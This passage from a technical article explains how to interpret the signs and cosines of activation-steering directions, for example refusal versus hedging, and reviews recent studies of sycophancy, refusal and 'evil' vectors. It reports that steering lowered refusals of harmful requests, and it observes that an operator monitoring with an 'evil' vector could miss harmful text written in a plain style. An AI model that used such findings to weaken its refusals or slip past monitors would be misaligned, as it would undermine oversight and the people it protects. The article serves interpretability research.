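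Controlling for length can also make almost no difference. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) found that telling a model to adopt a persona made its responses longer and worse at following instructions. The odds of satisfying a requirement were about an eighth as high with a persona as without one (odds ratio 0.124), and adjusting for length barely changed the ratio (0.127). The paper treats length as a mediator, something the persona changes that may in turn affect the result. These are again measurements of outputs, but they show that a difference in length between two groups need not explain their other differences.

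Some researchers remove unwanted components without naming them. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) extracted vectors for 171 emotions from a Gemma model, following an earlier study that had found such vectors responding to things unrelated to emotion. To clean the vectors, it found the main axes of variation in emotionally neutral text, took enough of them to cover half the variance, and projected these out of every emotion vector. This removed 18% of the vectors' total squared length.

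If two vectors each lose 18%, the removed parts could have contributed between −0.18 and +0.18 to their cosine. This could reverse the sign of a weak cosine, but not of one as large as −0.4. The method estimates the unwanted part from separate text, as Saad and colleagues advise, but it removes the response-length component only if the neutral texts differ in length and the model represents that difference strongly.

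### Two kinds of agreement

A shared component can also dominate a direction at some layers but not others. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared sycophantic agreement, in which a model repeats a user's false claim (such as 18 − 12 = 5), with genuine agreement, in which the claim is true (18 − 12 = 6). They used only questions that the model answered correctly when nobody suggested an answer, so ignorance could not explain its agreement with a false claim.

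The direction for each behaviour came from computing a difference in means in each of nine datasets, then using SVD to find the main direction common to the nine. In layers 2 to 10, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine of about 0.99. They began to separate around layer 10, and by layer 25 the cosine was about 0.07. From layer 30 onwards they moved partly back together. Directions for praising the user had cosines below 0.2 with both throughout.

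In the early layers, the direction named "sycophantic agreement" is almost entirely a direction for agreement. An analyst would find sycophancy and honest agreement nearly identical there but nearly unrelated at layer 25. Response length is unlikely to explain the later separation, because the answers "5" and "6" are equally long. Length could contribute to the praise direction, since the researchers created those examples by adding praise to the response.

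The value at layer 25 may understate what the two kinds of agreement still share. The negative examples for each behaviour can include the other kind of agreement, so each direction may partly subtract the other. If sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and disagreement were equally large groups whose mean activations were perpendicular and equally long, contrasting each kind of agreement with the other two groups would give directions with a cosine of −0.5. For that cosine to be 0.07 instead, the means of the two agreeing groups would need a cosine of about 0.65 with each other. The sign of such a small value is also weak evidence, because SVD does not determine the sign of each main direction.

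Similar text can accompany different activations inside the model. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, studied three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations involving social pressure. A classifier given only the text identified the mode 57.8% of the time, whereas guessing among three equally common modes would be right about 33% of the time. From layer 14 onwards, a linear boundary separated the modes' activations perfectly. But the modes also responded most strongly to different inputs, so some of that separation may reflect the situation the user described rather than how the model was being sycophantic.

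### An "evil" vector that responds to dread

An experiment posted on an online forum in 2026 shows that what raises a direction's projection can be very different from what its name suggests. The experimenters asked Qwen2.5-7B to give evil and normal answers to the same questions, and took the difference between the mean activations at layer 20. Adding the resulting "evil" vector made the model give evil responses, which an AI judge gave an average evil score of 92.89 out of 100.

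To find out what a steering vector represented, researchers added a new word to the model's vocabulary. They trained only the word's embedding, the list of numbers that stands for it at the model's input, on responses produced by steering with the vector. When they prompted the model to explain the word, its explanation described something closer to existential dread than to evil.

They then tested this description by prompting the model for answers that were full of dread but not evil. These answers projected about as strongly on the "evil" vector as the steered responses did, yet their average evil score was only 18.71. Answers that were evil without dread projected slightly less strongly. That difference isn't reliable, but the high projection of the answers full of dread shows that the vector responds to more than evil.

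The sycophancy vector showed a milder version of the problem. Answers that were warm but not sycophantic also projected strongly on it, but their judged sycophancy score was 55.37, compared with 89.13 for steered responses. For a third vector, named for hallucination (making things up), the model described its new word as mysticism. Mystical answers also projected strongly on this vector, but the judge still gave them high hallucination scores, perhaps because they corrected false claims and then went along with them.

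These results come from one small model and depend on an AI judge. The mismatch probably arises because a model told to be evil writes like a theatrical villain, so the contrast with normal answers includes a dark, dramatic tone. That tone could also give the "evil" vector a negative cosine with a direction for calm or matter-of-fact writing. Harmful instructions written in a plain, friendly style might then project low on the vector, and an operator monitoring for evil with it could miss them.

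## Steering tests of whether a negative projection means opposition

A direction's name is a guess about what it does, and steering can test that guess. The researcher adds the direction to the activations in one run, subtracts it in another, and checks whether the behaviour increases in one and decreases in the other. If so, the researcher knows which sign increases the behaviour, regardless of how the software or labels determined the original sign.

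### The two-way test

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, ran a standard version of this test on two-choice questions, steering at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength, they subtracted the model's score for the other answer from its score for the answer that showed the behaviour, then fitted a straight line to these differences. The slope is positive if the vector works as labelled and negative if it has the opposite effect.

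A slope can hide part of the result. Let f(c) be the amount of the behaviour at strength c. The change from the unsteered model splits exactly into two parts:

$$f(c)-f(0)=\frac{f(c)-f(-c)}{2}+\frac{f(c)+f(-c)-2f(0)}{2}.$$

The first part reverses when c changes sign, and the second stays the same. Suppose a model refuses 40% of requests unsteered, 70% with the vector added and 20% with it subtracted. The signed part is +25 points and the unsigned part is +5, so the vector points towards refusal. If adding and subtracting both cut refusals to 20%, the signed part is zero and the unsigned part is −20. That vector disrupts refusal, but neither of its directions represents refusal. A line fitted to strengths symmetric about zero captures only the signed part, so the researcher should look at the whole curve.

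Removing a direction v cannot replace this test, because it changes an activation x to x − (x·v)v, which is the same for v and −v. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) explains that adding directions tests whether they are sufficient to produce a behaviour, while removing them gives evidence on whether they are necessary.

The test also needs controls. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) steered sycophancy on 20 prompts that were not used to extract the direction, counted how many scores rose and how many fell, and rated whether the text was still coherent. It repeated the experiment with random directions at the same strength. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) adds that the usual number of contrast examples makes a check for overfitting necessary.

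A steering result applies only to the model and layer tested. In *No Matter Who You Are* (2026), adding features associated with addressing a listener raised sycophancy in instruction-tuned models, and subtracting them lowered it. In the corresponding base models, the same kind of steering often failed to move sycophancy in the intended direction. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, began the search for a steering layer by finding the layer where adding and subtracting the vector gave the largest difference in the intended direction. This is sensible for control, but it skips any layer where the vector has the opposite effect. An analyst who measured a cosine of −0.4 at layer 20 needs a steering result from that same layer.

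### Correct on average, wrong on a third of samples

Tan and colleagues were the first to document how often a vector with the right average effect fails on individual questions. They called this kind of failure anti-steerability. They tested 40 datasets on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. In several datasets, the vector shifted the model's answers the wrong way on almost half of the questions, and in some, the effects formed two separate clusters, one of them negative.

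Braun and colleagues followed this up in 2025 with 36 of these multiple-choice datasets on the same Llama model, using 250 questions to build each vector and 500 to test it. All seven of their prompt formats gave a positive average effect, but about a third of samples overall moved the wrong way, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% between datasets. They measured the gap between the scores of the two answers, so a sample could move the wrong way without the model changing its choice.

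Steering can move some samples the wrong way even when the vector's sign is correct. If the software returned −v instead of v, most samples would move the wrong way, and reversing the vector would fix them. But if v is correctly oriented and fails on a third of samples, reversing it would make it fail on roughly two-thirds. If v fails on half the samples, neither sign works for more samples than the other.

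A small test may not distinguish the two problems. If a correctly oriented vector moves each prompt the right way with probability two-thirds, a majority of five prompts will move the wrong way about 21% of the time. With 20 prompts, the chance falls to about 4%.

Braun and colleagues found that two measurements taken before any steering predict how reliable it will be. The first is how closely the differences within individual contrast pairs align with their average, which is the steering vector, and the second is how well the positive and negative activations separate along that vector. Datasets with high values on these measurements had larger steering effects and fewer reversals. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) concludes that a single straight direction is often too simple to approximate how the model represents the behaviour.

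The format of the question also affects steering results. Tan and colleagues randomised which letter stood for the behaviour when they built their vectors, yet some vectors still worked better when the target answer was A and others when it was B. Researchers should therefore test every question with the options in both orders.

### The answer-basin account of reversals

*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for some of these failures. In the paper, an answer's basin is the set of all replies that give that answer, and the basin's mass is the total probability of those replies. On this hypothesis, much of the structure of a direction labelled "correct" comes from which answers the model already favours. The direction would look like one for correctness as long as the favoured answers are mostly correct.

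One steering test used Gemma-3-4B, a small base model, with questions about social bias and safety. The vector was the difference in means between correct and wrong answers, and it was kept fixed throughout. Adding it gave more help to whichever answer the model already favoured, even when that answer was wrong.

A steering vector that strengthens whichever answer the model already favours could raise the average probability of a correct answer while lowering it on many questions. In an invented example, the vector doubles the odds of the favoured answer. A correct answer that starts at 70% rises to 82%, and one that starts at 30% falls to 18%. If two-thirds of the questions start at 70% and the rest at 30%, the average probability of a correct answer rises by about four points, although it falls on a third of the questions.

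A vector's direction may also reverse depending on which examples are used to build it. Yu and colleagues built one set of vectors from questions where the model favoured the correct answer and another from questions where it favoured the wrong one, always subtracting wrong from correct. The two sets pointed in opposing directions in a two-dimensional PCA projection, though PCA can exaggerate such a contrast because it selects the directions of greatest variation. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, linear probes trained on the first kind of question chose correct answers more often than a simple probability baseline, while probes trained on the second kind chose them less often.

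The most direct evidence comes from probes that Yu and colleagues trained only on pairs of wrong answers, to identify which of the two the model favoured. In Qwen2.5-7B, such a probe picked the correct answer to 78% of science questions, compared with 50% for the baseline.

The account may also explain Im and Li's finding that their refusal vector made refusing less likely on questions where the model already preferred to refuse. If the model disfavoured the refusing answer in most of their pairs, the vector would point towards disfavoured answers. A simpler possible explanation is that a high probability has more room to fall than to rise.

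The model's own preference is another component that the refusal and hedging directions might share. If the model favoured the refusals in one set of examples and disfavoured the hedged answers in the other, the two directions would tend to point away from each other for that reason. Yu and colleagues did not test hedging, and their steering results come from one model choosing between fixed answers.

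### A reversed vector that negation does not repair

A vector can also have the wrong effect on average, even when labels determined its sign. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) reported this for difference-in-means vectors on three of four tasks: sycophancy in all three models tested, toxicity in Llama-3.1-8B, and refusal in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

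Their measurements of the first word of the reply are weak evidence of reversal. They counted a failure when the steered model gave the target word a lower probability than an opposing word, but the unsteered model may have done the same. A control built from random directions failed by this measure on 60% to 86% of inputs in most conditions, which suggests that the unsteered model often did.

The full replies are better evidence because they have an unsteered baseline. Without steering, Qwen refused 78% of harmful requests. Adding the refusal vector lowered this to between 36% and 44%, depending on the layer. In Llama, the refusal rate fell from 62% to between 24% and 52%.

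Azizi and colleagues attribute the problem to what they call sharp directions. They used a matrix of second derivatives to measure how abruptly the model's output responds to small changes in the steering vector. Along the sharpest directions, a tiny change can alter the output greatly, and the effect varies from prompt to prompt. These directions made up only 1% to 5% of a typical vector's squared length. When the researchers removed them from the refusal vector, adding it raised refusals to 88% to 98% in Qwen and 74% to 76% in Llama.

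The cleaned vector worked better than the negated original vector in all four conditions where the refusal vector was reversed, by 23 to 38 points, and in eight of ten sycophancy conditions. At layer 10 in Qwen, the refusal rate was 98% with the cleaned vector and 68% with the negated one.

That 68% is still below the unsteered 78%, so adding and subtracting the original vector both reduced refusals. If adding it gave about 40% at the same strength, the signed part would be −14 points and the unsigned part −24. In that case the vector was somewhat reversed, but most of the drop in refusals was damage that would occur with either sign. The reversal is uncertain because subtracting the vector at the same layer left only 32% refusals in a separate jailbreaking test with a different judge, and using that figure would make the signed part slightly positive.

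Adding or subtracting the sharp component by itself disrupted the output. Adding it at high strength made 70% to 100% of replies to harmful requests incoherent, while subtracting it made Llama refuse every request.

Cleaning removes at most 5% of a vector's squared length, so it hardly changes the vector's direction, and the cleaned and original vectors have a cosine of at least 0.974. If the original refusal vector had a cosine of −0.4 with a hedging vector, the cleaned refusal vector would have a cosine between about −0.60 and −0.18 with it. Both refusal vectors would look "anti-hedging", although adding one makes the model refuse less and adding the other makes it refuse more.

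### Opposite vectors with the same effect

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) provides the clearest case of a vector and its negative having the same effect. The researchers added vectors for concepts such as "bread" to the activations of Gemma 3 27B and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. In their standard set-up, the model never reported an injected thought when they had not added a vector.

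They then took pairs of concepts, A and B, and injected A − B and B − A separately. If detection depended on how far an activation lies along a single direction, at most one of the two could trigger it. Both vectors triggered detection in 23.3% of 1,000 pairs of concepts that the model detected fairly often, and in 3.2% of 1,000 pairs of concepts that it rarely detected.

The cause seems to be a set of features that promote the answer "No". Many of these are most active without steering and become less active as the steering gets stronger in either direction, because features in earlier layers, each sensitive to particular directions, suppress them. A large part of the response therefore does not depend on the sign of the steering. This makes sense for detecting something unusual and may be less common for refusing or hedging. But a researcher who has only added a vector does not know what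 subtracting it will do.

Strong steering can have a similar result. In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to turn sycophancy up and down gradually. As one comparison, they steered Gemma-2-9B with a difference in means for sycophancy on mathematics questions where the user suggests a wrong answer.

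| Steering strength | Honest answers | Sycophantic answers | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| −180 | 45.7% | 18.6% | 35.7% |
| −80 | 35.7% | 41.4% | 22.9% |
| 0 | 24.3% | 57.1% | 18.6% |
| +120 | 15.7% | 82.9% | 1.4% |
| +180 | 45.7% | 18.6% | 35.7% |

Between −80 and +120, the vector passes the two-way test. At 180, adding and subtracting the vector give identical rates, and more than a third of the answers are neither honest nor sycophantic, so steering this strong is probably breaking the model's answers. A researcher who tested only the extremes would conclude that the vector's sign has no effect.

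The method that Chen and colleagues propose gives steadier control without using a sign at all. It finds 100 or 150 principal components of the differences between sycophantic and honest prompts. If P is the matrix with these components as rows and μ is a fixed centre, it replaces each activation h with

$$\tilde h=\mu+\beta^2P^{\top}P(h-\mu)+\beta\,(I-P^{\top}P)(h-\mu).$$

Reversing the sign of any component leaves PᵀP unchanged. The method stretches or shrinks what is already in the activation and does not push it towards one end. Over nine combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between β and honesty was 0.92, compared with −0.12 for adding the difference in means. The high correlation depends on careful tuning, since replacing β² with β^1.5 lowered it to 0.32. Being able to steer behaviour both ways with this method doesn't show which end of any component corresponds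 to sycophancy.

### Different vectors with the same effect

Even a vector that passes the two-way test need not be the model's own direction for the behaviour. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove this for small steering strengths, where the change in the model's output scores is approximately

$$\Delta o\approx c\,Jv.$$

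Here J is the matrix of derivatives of the output scores with respect to the activation. If a vector n has no effect on the output, then Jn = 0 and J(v + n) = Jv. Adding any nonzero multiple of n to v therefore gives a different vector with the same effect, and we cannot distinguish the two by steering.

The sign of the effect survives this argument. Since J(−v) = −Jv, reversing a vector reverses its effect as long as the approximation holds and the effect isn't zero. The sign of a cosine does not survive. For a hedging direction h,

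$$(v+tn)\cdot h=v\cdot h+t\,(n\cdot h),$$

so if n is not perpendicular to h, some value of t makes the cosine positive and another makes it negative. All these versions of the refusal vector would steer refusal equally well. Steering can therefore establish which end of a vector produces refusals, but the same experiment cannot establish whether the vector's cosine with hedging has any meaning.

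The experiments support a weaker claim than the proof does. Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B towards five traits, such as formality and politeness, then added random perpendicular vectors of length 1. The traits' scores usually changed by less than 0.2 standard deviations. However, the added vectors were relatively small if the steering vectors were much longer than 1, as raw differences in means often are.

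In another test, the perpendicular vector was as long as the steering vector v. Adding it moved Qwen's output scores 85% to 105% as far as steering had, so the outputs were far from identical even if the trait scores were similar. The paper emphasises that the addition moved Qwen's scores only 0.67 to 0.73 times as far as replacing v with a random vector of equal length. A ratio of about 0.71 would be expected even if the model ignored no direction, because the replacement changes the activation √2 times as much. Llama's ratios, from 0.47 to 0.68, are better evidence that a model ignores some directions.

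Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimate that most directions in activation space do not affect the model's output, because activations from 200 prompts varied along only about 60 to 140 axes. With one activation per prompt, activations from 200 prompts can vary along at most 199 axes in any model. They acknowledge that they did not verify that the axes with little variation are the ones that do not affect the output.

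In one of their comparisons, for sentiment in Llama, the difference in means and the first principal component had a cosine of −0.54, yet the outputs they produced differed by only 0.19 standard deviations. This could suggest that a negative cosine doesn't imply opposite effects, but the test compared only the two steered outputs with each other, so neither vector may have had much effect. Subtracting each vector would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The vectors that Braun and colleagues built from different prompt formats are firmer evidence that different directions can steer alike, because they performed similarly despite cosines as low as 0.07.

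### Steering one behaviour and measuring another

Testing for opposition requires steering along one direction and measuring the other behaviour. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, did this for 67 behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. They first tested each difference-in-means vector on its own behaviour, and 47 to 52 vectors passed in each model. They then steered with those vectors at five strengths, and another model scored every reply on all 67 behaviours.

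The cosine between two vectors explained at most 19% of the variation in these cross-effects. A vector's cosine with the refusal direction was not positively correlated with its effect on refusal. Raj found only a modest relationship between cosines and cross-effects in four models.

Cross-effects also depended on which trait in a pair was steered. Among the pairs where both effects were statistically significant, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between two directions has only one sign, so it cannot predict both results.

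For example, suppose the refusal vector is r = (1, 0) and the hedging vector is h = (−0.4, 0.92), so their cosine is −0.4. Suppose also that adding a vector changes refusal by its first coordinate, and hedging by half its first coordinate plus its second. Adding h then raises hedging by 0.72 and lowers refusal by 0.4, while adding r raises refusal by 1 and hedging by 0.5. Both vectors are correctly oriented, but refusal looks "anti-hedging" only when the researcher steers with h.

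Cross-effects don't require overlap between the vectors either. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) took a steering vector for one behaviour and removed its component along another behaviour's direction at every layer. The altered vector still produced its own behaviour and could still produce the other one. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, the main axis of the concept vectors closely matched the direction separating detected from undetected concepts. That axis had a cosine of only −0.09 with the refusal direction, yet removing the refusal direction from the model raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%.

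### Steering refusal and hedging both ways

For the running example, the researcher would steer with each vector at the layer where the cosine was −0.4, using several strengths of both signs. The prompts should include borderline requests and questions with uncertain answers, none of them from the extraction data. For each reply, the researcher would record its length, its number of hedging words per hundred words, whether it is a refusal and whether it is coherent.

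| Explanation of the −0.4 | Steering results that would support it |
|---|---|
| Arbitrary sign | Adding the hedging vector makes answers less hedged, and subtracting it makes them more hedged. |
| Labelling convention | Each vector raises its own behaviour when added, but its effect on the other behaviour changes sign when the researcher rebuilds it with another reasonable baseline. |
| Shared component, such as length | Adding the refusal vector shortens replies and lowers hedging. The effect on hedging disappears among replies of equal length, or when the researcher removes the length direction. |
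| Real opposition | Adding either vector raises its own behaviour and lowers the other, subtracting it does the reverse, and this holds with new baselines and equal lengths. |

An arbitrary sign is the simplest case, because reversing the hedging vector corrects its effect and changes its cosine with the refusal vector from −0.4 to +0.4. The researcher should also check the refusal vector, because if both vectors have the opposite of their intended effects, reversing both leaves the cosine at −0.4.

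Steering with the original vectors alone cannot rule out that an apparent opposition comes from how the examples were labelled. Subtracting Zhong and Li's compliant-persona direction would probably produce refusals, since some of its negative examples were instructions to refuse. Those refusals would look like opposition but would only reproduce the labels. Rebuilding the vector without those instructions would show whether the refusals depend on them.

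To test whether length explains the effect, the researcher can also steer along a length direction extracted from ordinary answers. If this changes hedging as much as the refusal vector does, length is enough to explain the effect. In Ong and colleagues' data, reply length accounted for at most 19% of the cross-effects, but a broader contrast between elaborate and terse replies accounted for about 64% of the variation, so the researcher should test for terseness too. If a cross-effect remains after the researcher removes a length direction, length is still not fully ruled out, because later layers could reintroduce it.

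Real opposition is the hardest result to establish, partly because flat refusals contain little hedging. If the refusal vector turns hedged answers into flat refusals, average hedging falls even when the vector has no effect on tentative wording. Researchers can control for this by checking whether answers become more confident on prompts that the model answers both with and without steering. On prompts that it refuses either way, real opposition should change "I don't think I should help with that" to "I won't help with that".

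Some results would support none of the four explanations. If adding and subtracting the refusal vector both reduce hedging, the steering is probably too strong or the effect doesn't depend on the vector's sign, and the researcher should try smaller strengths. If adding the refusal vector lowers hedging while adding the hedging vector raises refusals, the two behaviours affect each other but are not opposite ends of one scale.
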